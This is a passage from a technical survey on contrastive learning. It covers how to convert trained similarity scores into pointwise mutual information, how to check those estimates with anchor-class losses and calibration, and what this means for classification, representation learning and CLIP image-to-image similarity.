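*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs other relevance tables, for which correct ranking requires exponential size with a single vector per item but only polynomial size with several. By the 2k + 1 result, these tables must include queries with a very large number of relevant documents. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, training improved single-vector models only marginally but improved multi-vector models substantially.

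### From relevance back to PMI

All these bounds and benchmarks treat relevance as yes or no, and ranking the relevant documents first is weak evidence that the scores match PMI. Suppose there is one query for each of the 1,035 pairs of LIMIT's 46 documents, and each query occurs equally often with its two relevant documents and rarely, but equally often, with each of the others. Four-dimensional embeddings can then rank the relevant documents first by a tiny margin, and 12 dimensions were enough in Weller and colleagues' training runs. Matching PMI up to a constant takes 45 dimensions, because all relevant query-document pairs must have one score and all irrelevant ones another.

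True PMI values also differ among relevant documents and among irrelevant ones. A document with a PMI of 6 and one with a PMI of 2 may both count as relevant, and a model can rank them in the wrong order and still have perfect recall.

Ranking items correctly by degree of association is harder, even when the exact values don't matter. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) studies embeddings that must satisfy many comparisons of the form "a is closer to b than to c". Its experiments used comparisons that some embedding of 128 to 1,024 dimensions satisfies, then searched for the best embedding with fewer dimensions. Its theory predicts that accuracy drops to about the 50% expected from guessing once the dimension falls below a constant fraction of the original. In the experiments, accuracy did fall close to that level when the dimension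 was small enough. An embedding can therefore have more than enough dimensions to find two relevant documents among a million, but far too few to order the rest by PMI.

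## Turning a trained score into PMI values and checking them

Ranking uses only the order of the scores, but getting PMI values in nats requires removing everything that training added to them. The order of the steps matters because the last one is valid only if the earlier ones are right.

### From score to PMI

The conversion to PMI starts with the score divided by τ. Some embedding models are published without their temperature, so the scale of the cosine is unknown. If PMI is a multiple of the cosine plus a constant, logistic regression can recover the multiplier and the constant. The regression takes the cosine as its only input and is fitted to distinguish held-out positive pairs from an equal number of random pairs. Its slope estimates 1/τ, and its intercept the constant.

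The next step is to correct the score for shifts caused by the training set-up. The binary loss with k negatives per positive requires adding log k. SigLIP requires adding log(N − 1), with the learned bias kept in the score. Negatives drawn from a distribution q(y|x) other than the marginal also require adding log q(y|x) − log p(y). With uniform negatives, for example, the park scored 0.182 with "a person" and −0.223 with "a dog". The corrections are log(0.5/0.75) = −0.405 and log(0.5/0.25) = 0.693, which give the correct PMI values of −0.223 and 0.470. For word2vec's 0.75 power, the correction is −0.25 log p(y), up to a constant. When a mining model picked the negatives, q is usually unknown, which makes this correction impossible.

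The one-directional softmax loss also leaves an unknown c(x) in the score. It can be estimated because the density ratio for a given x always averages to 1 over random partners:

Σ p(y) exp PMI(x, y) = Σ p(y|x) = 1

If the score is PMI(x, y) + c(x), the same average of exp s is exp c(x), so

c(x) = log Σ p(y) exp s(x, y)

Suppose a trained model gives the park a score of 1.777 with "a person" and 2.470 with "a dog". The exponentials are 5.91 and 11.82. Their average, weighted by the caption frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25, is 7.39, and its logarithm is 2. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves −0.223 and 0.470.

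Subtracting the weighted average score instead, which is 1.950 here, would make both PMI values 0.05 nats too high. This error grows as the PMI values spread out.

With real captions, one scores x against a random sample from the marginal and averages the exponentials of the scores. CLIP's scores can reach 100, and the exponential of 100 overflows 32-bit arithmetic, so it is safest to subtract the largest score from all of them before exponentiating and add it back after taking the logarithm. If the negatives came from a known q, one can also average the uncorrected exponentials over draws from q, which gives the same c(x).

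### When the average is unreliable

Each caption y contributes p(y) exp PMI(x, y) to the average. This term equals p(y|x), the probability that y is the partner of x, so a sample that misses the likely partners misses most of the average.

Suppose a caption for a given image has a 90% chance of coming from a narrow group of captions, each with a PMI of 10 nats. That group makes up 0.004% of all captions, so a random sample of 10,000 captions contains none of them about two thirds of the time. The estimate of c(x) is then 2.3 nats too low, and every PMI value for that image is 2.3 nats too high. If the sample contains one caption from the group, the PMI values are about 0.8 nats too low.

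The relative standard error of the average is √((R − 1)/m), where m is the number of random captions and R is the average density ratio over the true partners of x. For the park, R is 1.12, so 100 captions give an error of 3.5%. In the narrow-group example, R is about 20,000, and reducing the error to 10% takes two million captions. Held-out positive pairs give a better estimate of R than the random sample, which may contain none of the captions that make R large.

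*ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates MI between experimental time series, calls this normalising constant the main difficulty of neural MI estimators. When the constant is part of the training loss, its sampling noise also affects the gradients and can make training unstable.

Normalising can damage a score that is already correct. In *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) gave several MI estimators the exact PMI function for Gaussian data with an MI of 12.8 nats. Averaging the PMI over true pairs came close to this value. The Donsker-Varadhan estimator, which also subtracts the logarithm of the average exponential of the score, was far too high for small batches. So if the loss leaves no unknown offset, it is better to use the average exponential to check the score than to correct it.

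For a single constant C, as under the symmetric softmax loss, a different identity avoids the problem of rare partners. If s equals PMI, then

(average of σ(s) over positive pairs) + (average of σ(s) over random pairs) = 1

This holds because σ(PMI) = r/(1 + r), where r is the density ratio, and a given pair is r times as likely among positive pairs as among random ones. The two averages therefore add up to the average of r over random pairs, which is 1. In the kitchen-and-park table, they are 0.516 and 0.484. Adding 2 to every score raises their sum to 1.75, so one can find C by lowering all the scores by the same amount until the sum is 1.

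Since σ never exceeds 1, no single random pair can dominate. *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (2023) builds this condition into the training loss as a "balance criterion". Using the condition to find a separate c(x) for each image would require several known captions per image, which most collections lack.

### Training with an anchor class

The other option is a loss that leaves no unknown offset. Ryu and colleagues call their extra answer, "none of the candidates is the partner", the anchor class. The loss is

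−K/(K + ν) × average of log( exp s(x, y₁) / (ν + Σ exp s(x, yᵢ)) )

−ν/(K + ν) × average of log( ν / (ν + Σ exp s(x, yᵢ)) )

The first average is over questions in which y₁ is the true partner, and the second is over questions with K random candidates and no true partner. Both sums run over all K candidates. As before, ν is the ratio of how often the answer is "none" to how often it is any one particular candidate.

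To see why this fixes the scale, suppose a question pairs the park with one caption of each kind, with ν = 1. The true probability of "none" is 1/(1 + 0.8 + 1.6) = 0.29. The uncorrected scores of 1.777 and 2.470 give the right odds between the two captions, 1 to 2, but give "none" a probability of only 0.05. Lowering both scores by 2 corrects that probability without changing the odds. With unlimited data and an unrestricted score, the loss is therefore lowest when the score equals PMI, for any ν above zero.

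The anchor needs no extra encoding. For each image in a batch of B pairs, the captions of the other B − 1 images serve as the options of a multiple-choice question with no correct answer, and replacing one of them with the image's own caption adds the correct answer.

Miller, Weniger and Forré (2022) had already published the same loss in *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference*, for inferring a scientific simulator's parameters from its output. They set the balance through γ = K/ν, the ratio of questions with a right answer to questions without one, and recommend a value of about 1. Varying γ between 0.1 and 10 made little difference in their tests, but learning could become slow or unstable outside that range.

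Ryu and colleagues use ν = 1 and K = B − 1, so γ is 63 for a batch of 64, far outside that range. Their results were still good, which suggests that the best ν depends on the data. Miller and colleagues also note that with finite data and a limited network, the average of exp s will not be exactly 1 even with this loss.

### How well the anchor works

Ryu and colleagues tested their estimates on data from *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024), which covers Gaussian variables, images of digits, and embeddings of film reviews. The benchmark gives images and texts a known MI by pairing items of the same class. If there are two equally common digits and paired images share only the digit, their MI is exactly one bit. Each further independent pair placed alongside adds one bit, and random errors in the matching produce the values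 in between.

The tests covered MI from 2 to 10 bits, with 20 runs for each estimator. The batch size was 64, although the appendix gives 16 for the Gaussian data. At 64, the usual softmax estimate cannot exceed log K, which is 6 bits. The plug-in estimate from an anchor-trained model followed the true MI most closely on all three kinds of data. The binary loss did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on images and text.

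These tests measure only the average PMI, which is the MI. When the matching has no random errors, every true pair in the image and text data has the same PMI, so a model can estimate MI perfectly without distinguishing degrees of association.

The protein experiment comes closer to testing individual pairs. Ryu and colleagues trained scoring functions on pairs of interacting proteins, using 1,024-dimensional embeddings from a protein language model. One dataset had 22,229 pairs of a kinase (an enzyme that modifies other proteins) and its target, and the other had 1,702 pairs of a ligand (a signalling molecule) and its receptor. In each of 20 runs, they held out 170 proteins and predicted interactions among them from the estimated PMI. The table shows AUROC, the probability that an interacting pair scores higher than a non-interacting one, with the standard deviation across runs.

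| Loss | Kinase and target | Ligand and receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with anchor | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |
| Binary | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Least-squares fit of the density ratio | 0.76 ± 0.07 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |

If we treat the runs as independent, the anchor's lead over the binary loss is about 1.3 standard errors for kinases and 4 for ligands, so only the ligand lead is convincing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether the PMI values are right.

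Ryu and colleagues left the ordinary softmax loss out of their experiment because its scores contain an arbitrary function of one protein. But the normalisation above can remove that function, so the experiment does not show whether training with an anchor is better than correcting the scores afterwards.

### Other estimators of the density ratio

*Neural Methods for Point-wise Dependency Estimation* (Tsai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) is the main forerunner of this work. It calls the density ratio "point-wise dependency". One of its methods trains a binary classifier and multiplies the classifier's odds by the number of random pairs per positive pair, which is the log k correction. Another fits the ratio by least squares, using a loss that matches the spectral contrastive loss up to a factor of 2. A third maximises the average score of positive pairs while keeping the average of exp s over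 random pairs at 1, so the identity becomes a constraint on training. On pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussians, the first two methods had the smallest variance among the low-bias estimators.

When true and random pairs are very easy to tell apart, a nearly perfect classifier may still misestimate the density ratio. Researchers call this problem the density chasm. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) addresses it for distributions at least 20 nats apart. Related methods add up small changes along a path between the two distributions, which can take 100 network evaluations. The paper's method needs only one, and the paper reports competitive accuracy.

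*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) tests a related approach on Gaussian data with up to 320 dimensions, where the true MI is 81.7 nats. Both methods are worth considering when the goal is to estimate ratios rather than build a searchable set of embeddings.

For text, one can prompt a language model instead of training a scoring function, as *PromptNCE* does. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that also trains no scoring function but requires access to the model's probability for each token.

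### Testing on data with known PMI

The most direct check is to train the same kind of model on artificial data whose PMI is known. Czyż and colleagues build such data from mixtures of simple distributions, whose densities, and therefore PMI, can be calculated for any pair. Stretching or bending x and y separately makes the data look more complicated, but if each transformation is smooth and reversible, the PMI of every pair stays the same.

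The comparison with the true PMI has to be pair by pair. Czyż and colleagues trained three estimators on half of 5,000 points from a mixture of four Gaussians. The true MI was 0.36 nats, and the estimates were 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35. For the two estimators without an unknown c(x), the histogram of scores was also close to that of the true PMI values. But the individual scores did not match the true PMI well, even with the offsets removed. The errors were in regions with few data points, so they hardly affected the average or the histogram, but someone looking for unusual pairs needs accurate values there.

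*Beyond Normal* (2023) made a similar comparison for the Student distribution, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian, after neural estimators failed to estimate its MI.

The artificial data should also have the same number of dimensions and examples as the real data. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, hid a one-dimensional signal in noisy vectors of 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, the sizes that two protein language models use. With 7,352 training examples, all three estimators they tried recovered much less than the true MI. The estimates still agreed across random seeds and ranked stronger signals above weaker ones, so neither check revealed the error.

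A scoring function that was given the direction of the signal recovered 98.7% of the MI in 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% in 5,120, which shows that the information was available. But this function also had only one input dimension, so the experiment does not separate the difficulty of finding the direction from the difficulty of fitting thousands of inputs.

### Checks that need only real data

If a score equals PMI, its exponential averages to 1 over random captions for each image and over random images for each caption. Subtracting c(x) forces the first condition to hold, which leaves the second as a test. In the kitchen-and-park table, the ratios for "a dog" are 0.4 and 1.6, which average to 1. If the temperature were half the correct value, all scores would double, and after subtracting c(x) the averages would be 0.93 for "a person" and 1.21 for "a dog" instead of 1. Rescaling the captions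 as well would be a mistake, because it would hide this error without correcting the scores.

Some wrong tables also pass this test, such as one that scores every pair zero or the correct table with its rows exchanged. Miller and colleagues use a stricter version. For a fixed y, they weight random draws of x by exp s(x, y), which should turn them into draws from p(x|y). They then train a separate classifier to tell the weighted draws from real ones. The model trained with the anchor class and the one trained with the plain softmax loss both estimated the simulator's parameters accurately, but the classifier could tell the draws apart only for the plain softmax model, because of the c(x) in its score.

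Another check is to train again with a different K. After the offsets are removed, the two models' PMI values should agree, because the PMI target does not depend on K. If they disagree, the model is probably too restricted or has too little data, since K changes which errors raise the loss most. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models can share the same error. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on K when training used fresh data at every step, and less so when the training pairs were fixed.

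Repeating the estimate with new seeds and new random pairings also helps. For one small part of their protein data, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues got an MI estimate of −0.064 on one computer and 0.623 on another, with identical code, data and seed. In a separate test, they kept the trained scoring functions fixed and changed only how they paired items at random. Estimates from one pairing scheme averaged only 70 to 74% of those from two other schemes. They recommend at least three independent runs, at least two pairing schemes, and a baseline from mismatched pairs, which shows how large an estimate can arise by chance.

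Calibration tests whether the PMI values are the right size. Suppose we take 10,000 held-out positive pairs and a million random pairs, and select all those with an estimated PMI near 3. The fraction of positive pairs in this group should be about 20 (e³) times the fraction of random pairs. If the group contains 2,000 random pairs, it should contain about 400 positive pairs. If it contains only 150, the observed ratio is 7.5, which is a PMI of 2.0, so the model overestimates the group's PMI by about 1 nat.

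This check tests only averages within each group, so a model that scores every pair zero would pass it. It also stops working at high PMI. If all 10,000 positive pairs had a PMI of 15, we would expect only about 0.3 pairs out of the million random ones to fall in the same group.

Finally, counts are reliable for frequent pairs. If two words occur together 100 times, and each is much more common on its own, the standard error of their estimated PMI is about 0.1 nats. Photographs do not repeat, but groups of them do. For any group of images A and group of captions B,

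p(A, B) / (p(A) p(B)) = average of exp PMI(x, y) over random pairs with x in A and y in B

One can therefore count how often images labelled as kitchens have captions that mention dogs, and compare the resulting ratio with the average of the model's exponentiated PMI values. Averaging the PMI values before exponentiating would give a lower number.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
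|---|---|---|
| Scores flatten at the highest and lowest PMI | The temperature is too high, since cosine scores span at most 2/τ | Lower τ, or use a similarity without a fixed range |
| Rows differ by a constant | The one-directional softmax loss left c(x) in the score | Subtract the log of the average exponential for each x, or train with an anchor |
| All values are off by the same amount | log k or C is still in the score | Add log k, or find C from the balance condition |
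| A row's values jump when the random sample changes | A few rare partners carry most of the average | Use a larger sample, or train with an anchor |
| Popular items rank lower than their PMI implies | They are more common among the negatives than among true partners | Add log q(y) − log p(y) |
| Popular items rank too low for guessing the partner, but the scores match PMI | PMI discounts common items | Add log p(y) |
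| Popular items rank higher than their PMI implies | The negatives were uniform, or followed a flattened distribution as in word2vec | Add log q(y) − log p(y) |
| Related items score lower than counts suggest | The negatives came from the same dataset or from a mining model | Draw negatives from the whole collection |
| Rows average to 1 but columns do not | The temperature is wrong, or the model fits poorly | Refit the scale on held-out pairs |
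| Values change with K | The model is too restricted, data are scarce, or a mask makes the target depend on K | Add dimensions or data, or remove the mask |
| True pairs score far higher in training than in held-out data | The model has memorised its training pairs | Use more data or a more restricted encoder |
| Values are stable across seeds but too close to zero on artificial data | There are too few examples for the number of input dimensions | Reduce the input dimensions, or collect more pairs |

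## Using the score for classification and representation learning

Many users of a contrastive model classify images with it or feed its embeddings to another model, without ever converting its scores to PMI. Closer agreement with PMI does not necessarily improve either use. For classification with text prompts, however, a theorem gives conditions under which scores close to PMI guarantee a good classifier.

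### From text embeddings to a linear classifier

Zero-shot classifiers often use several prompts per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "an example of a dog". Let Y_c be the set of prompts for class c, and P(Y_c) the probability that a random caption belongs to it. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* analyses a classifier that gives class c the score

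(average of s(x, y) over the prompts in Y_c) + log P(Y_c)

where more common prompts count for more in the average. Because s is an inner product divided by τ, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the text embeddings first. The classifier is therefore linear in the image embedding.

Suppose s equals PMI plus a constant C. The ideal class score would be log P(Y_c|x), the log probability that the image's caption comes from the set. To get it, we would average the density ratios of the prompts and then take the logarithm. The classifier averages the logarithms instead, which gives a lower number:

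class score = log P(Y_c|x) − D_c(x) + C

Here D_c(x) is the KL divergence of the prompts' overall distribution within the class from their distribution for image x.

The theorem bounds from above the classifier's excess risk, which is its cross-entropy loss minus that of the best possible classifier, linear or not. The bound is the sum of two average divergences. The first compares the true label probabilities with the shares of the prompt sets, P(Y_c|x) divided by the total over all classes. It is zero if, for every image, captions name the classes in the same proportions as the labels. According to the paper, this should hold roughly, since each set is made by inserting a class name into the same templates. But captions and labels can differ. Suppose a benchmark whose classes include "dog" and "sofa" labels a photograph of a dog on a sofa "dog". If "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a sofa"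 are equally likely captions for it, the first divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, for this image.

The second term is the average of D_c(x) over images and their true classes. It is zero if, given the class, the image does not affect which template people use. Suppose "a photo of a dog" and "a drawing of a dog" are equally common overall, but people caption a photograph of a dog with the first 99% of the time and the second 1%. Then D_c(x) is 1.61 nats. The actual effect on the classifier may be much smaller, because if the templates shift in the same way for every class, all class scores fall by 1.61 and the classifier's probabilities stay the same. The proof does not account for this cancellation. With only one prompt per class, the second term is always zero.

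Offsets in the score matter little for classification. The constant C cancels when we compare classes, and so would any function c(x) left over from the one-directional softmax loss. An offset that varies with the caption would change the class scores, but a linear probe can absorb it in its biases. With unlimited labelled data, the best linear probe is at least as good as the classifier in the theorem, so the bound also applies to the probe.

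### What an error in the score costs

If every score is within Δ of PMI plus a constant, the bound on excess risk rises by at most 2Δ. Each class score is an average, so it changes by at most Δ. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by Δ and every other score rises by Δ, which narrows the gap between them by 2Δ. With ten classes, uniform guessing has a log loss of log 10, or 2.30 nats, so once Δ reaches 1.15 the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing.

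Real models are unlikely to satisfy this condition, because Δ is the largest error over all images and captions. In the earlier example of a million image-caption pairs with random 512-dimensional embeddings, the softmax loss was almost at its minimum, but the largest error among the trillion combinations was about 6 nats, which adds 12 nats to the bound.

If a pair never occurs, Δ is infinite, and so is the bound, but the actual extra loss can be tiny. For example, if a photograph certainly shows a dog and the model scores "truck" 10 nats below "dog" instead of infinitely far below, the extra loss is 0.00005 nats.

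The proof works under a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. Only errors in the class averages matter, so bad scores for captions about trucks don't affect how well the model tells cats from dogs. The proof also works if we take the largest class error for each image and average it over images. Even this weaker condition fails when a class prompt has zero probability for some images.

The theorem also does not show that a score far from PMI makes a bad classifier, and none of the paper's experiments measures Δ.

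### Better estimates, same features

*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen and colleagues) uses a thought experiment and early tests to show that maximising a tighter bound on mutual information (MI) can produce worse representations. One reason is that MI does not depend on how an encoder arranges information. Scrambling an embedding reversibly leaves its MI with its partner unchanged, but a linear classifier may no longer be able to use the embedding.

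Ryu and colleagues tested whether recovering the density ratio more fully helps. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 with several losses and a batch size of 256, then trained linear probes on the features. The anchor in the second row adds the answer "none of the candidates", which removes the softmax loss's unknown offset. The spherical score replaces the logarithm in that loss with another rule that also rewards correct probabilities.

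| Loss | Right class ranked first (%) | Right class in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 65.98 | 89.69 |
| Softmax with anchor | 65.74 | 89.24 |
| Least-squares fit of the density ratio | 65.59 | 88.4 |
| Binary | 61.69 | 87.33 |
| Spherical score with anchor | 4.33 | 17.91 |

The first two results are effectively equal. CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a percentage point.

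This comparison is a weak test of whether closeness to PMI matters, because the anchor mainly removes c(x), which cancels in classification. The shared encoder typically used for photographs also makes c(x) constant at an exact optimum. Ryu and colleagues suggest that this offset is either nearly constant or irrelevant to representation learning.

The last two rows are more informative because they show that the ideal score does not determine how good the features will be. With unlimited data and an unrestricted score, the bottom four losses would all recover the density ratio exactly, but their accuracies range from 4% to 66%. According to Ryu and colleagues, the binary loss is less accurate because it uses a single candidate, and the spherical score collapses because it is hard to optimise.

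### Why the features are useful

Ryu and colleagues attribute the features to fitting PMI with inner products, not to high MI. Fitting PMI this way requires compressing the PMI table, so items with similar associations tend to get similar vectors. This explanation is consistent with the results for the softmax losses, but the experiment did not measure how closely any of the models matched PMI.

Bizeul and colleagues instead propose a latent-variable model. Each group of related images shares a hidden variable for content, such as the object shown, and each image has its own variable for style, such as colour or orientation. In their account, contrastive losses work because they group embeddings by content, but they also collapse each group and so lose information about style.

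To test this, they trained a generative model called SimVAE to group ten altered copies of each image and reconstruct them. On CIFAR-10, a small neural network trained on its features reached 51.8% accuracy, compared with 36.8% for the best earlier generative model in the test and 67.4% for SimCLR, a contrastive method. Grouping related images therefore helped a lot even without a contrastive loss, but contrastive training still did better on these photographs. SimVAE predicted hair colour in portraits better than the contrastive methods did, as expected if those methods discard style.

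Many users also take their features from an earlier layer than the one that produces the score. In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, a CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs averaged 77.89% in linear probes on its final embeddings and 81.03% on the vectors just before the final projection. The earlier vectors did better even though the loss never fits their inner products to PMI. They are also longer, with 768 numbers instead of 512, which may explain some of the gain. Bizeul and colleagues suggest that earlier layers work better because they have collapsed less.

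The theorem about prompts helps explain why the network's architecture matters more for altered copies of photographs than for captions. Suppose x and y are crops, and Y_c contains all crops from photographs of class c. A dog crop always has another dog crop as its partner, so the first divergence is zero. But the partner comes from the same photograph, while Y_c includes crops from every dog photograph. If different photographs never produce the same crop, the second divergence is infinite, and even a perfect PMI score guarantees nothing about classification. Something else, most likely the network, must then place crops of different dogs near each other. Captions can avoid this problem because photographs of different dogs can share a caption.

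### The claim that learners converge on PMI

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. The paper's candidate for this shared model is PMI.

The argument assumes a world made of a sequence of discrete events. Each kind of observation, such as an image or a description, is a one-to-one function of the event. A contrastive learner treats two observations close together in time as a positive pair. Since a one-to-one function only relabels the events, two images have the same PMI as the two matching descriptions. If an image model and a text model each learn inner products equal to PMI plus a constant, the distance between two image embeddings must equal the distance between the matching text embeddings.

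Each positive pair here consists of two images or two texts, not an image and its caption as in CLIP. The argument also depends on a shared encoder that can represent the PMI table, and the paper's sufficient condition for this is very strict.

The one-to-one assumption fails whenever a description leaves something out. Suppose the only events are a sunny park and a rainy park, equally common, and the weather never changes between nearby moments. Two images with the same weather have a PMI of 0.69 nats, and two with different weather have a PMI of minus infinity. If both events are described as "a park", the PMI of the descriptions is zero, and the text model learns nothing about the weather. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that the information two kinds of data share may limit how closely their representations can match. In a preliminary test, longer captions brought text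 and image representations closer together.

The paper also studied colour in images and language. For images, it sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart from CIFAR-10 photographs, grouped similar colours, and calculated PMI from the counts. For language, it put 20 colour words into three simple sentences each and measured the distances between their embeddings in two language models, one of them contrastive. It then arranged the colours in three dimensions to fit each set of distances, and rotated, scaled and flipped the results to match a standard map of how people perceive colour. All the arrangements looked roughly like that map.

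This is evidence that PMI between pixel colours contains perceptual structure, but it does not show that a contrastive image model learns PMI, because the image PMI was calculated from counts, without a trained encoder. Nearby pixels tend to have similar colours because surfaces are continuous, so similar colours would have high PMI in almost any set of photographs. The comparison with language is more surprising, but it covers only 20 words, and the paper shows the match in plots without measuring how closely the two agree.

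The wider evidence for convergence is also hard to interpret. The paper compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, scoring each pair of models by the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours they shared. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Random neighbours would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, though choosing the best-matching layers raised the scores somewhat. A measure that compares all similarities, not just those between near neighbours, showed only a very weak trend. If the models were close to the same PMI table, that measure should show agreement too.

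### Image-to-image similarity after training on captions

CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, but people also use its embeddings to compare images with each other. The loss can leave the similarity between images undetermined. For example, suppose the embeddings of two images lie 10° either side of a line, and each caption's embedding lies 50° from the line, on the same side as its image. Each image has a cosine of 0.77 with its own caption and 0.50 with the other. If we exchange the two angles, all image-caption cosines stay the same, but the cosine between the images changes from 0.94 to −0.17.

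Several researchers have argued that this freedom makes CLIP's image-to-image similarities unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that the freedom disappears with many images. The image-caption cosines fix the image embeddings up to a linear transformation that must keep every embedding at length 1. In two dimensions, a third image rules out the exchange above, unless its embedding points in the same or opposite direction as one of the first two. In d dimensions there are d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, or 131,328 for d = 512, and CLIP trained on far more images than that.

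The proof assumes that the image-caption cosines are exact, but small errors in them can correspond to large changes in the image-to-image cosines. Suppose two images both have the coordinates (0.6, 0.8) and all captions lie close to (1, 0.001). Moving one image to (0.6, −0.8) changes its cosines with the captions by only about 0.0016, but its cosine with the other image falls from 1 to −0.28. Even if the image-caption cosines determine the image-to-image cosines, the latter may not be useful for search.

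*IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami et al., 2026) defends the misalignment hypothesis by analysing the gradient of CLIP's loss. One part of the gradient pulls an image embedding towards its caption's embedding, and another only keeps the image embedding at unit length. No part directly pulls two image embeddings together, although images with similar captions move towards similar places.

Magistri and colleagues then analysed the two matrices that project images and text into the shared space. They removed the directions that the product of these matrices stretches most or least, which they consider specific to images or to text. On 13 image-search datasets, this raised the average precision of a CLIP model from 46.3 to 52.8 without retraining, but it made searching for images with text worse.

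Herzog and Wang got similar gains by keeping only the directions along which the names of ImageNet classes vary most, but they explain the gains differently. The benchmarks count two images as a match if they show the same class of object, while the embeddings also record background, style and other objects. Removing that information helps even if nothing was misaligned. To distinguish between the two explanations, they included models whose training also compares images with images. The table shows average precision over 13 datasets.

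| Model | Image-to-image training | Original embeddings | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | No | 41.6 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 53.7 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 58.6 | 64.4 |

The projection helped SigLIP 2 as much as SigLIP, so the lack of an image-to-image loss is not needed to explain the gain. But it lowered precision by 2.3 points in a search for driving scenes with the same weather, where the background matters. On a simple test with cats and dogs, CLIP's image-to-image search scored 87.1, while two models trained only on images scored 81.8 and 84.3.

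These results favour Herzog and Wang's explanation for the benchmarks in dispute. But the models also differ in training data, and Herzog and Wang accept that their experiments do not rule out misalignment.

Neither side tests whether image-to-image cosines match a PMI. CLIP's training data contain no pairs of images, so we first have to define what counts as a pair. One natural choice is to draw a caption at random and then draw two images independently from those that fit it. The density ratio of images x and x′ is then

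Σ p(y) r(x, y) r(x′, y)

where r is the image-caption density ratio and the sum runs over all captions. In the kitchen-and-park table, this gives 1.12 for two kitchens or two parks and 0.88 for a kitchen and a park, or PMI values of 0.11 and −0.13. The calculation uses only image-caption scores, so it gives the same answer for both arrangements of angles in the earlier example, although their image-to-image cosines are 0.94 and −0.17. It can only detect what captions mention, so two street scenes get no credit for sharing the same weather if nobody writes about it.
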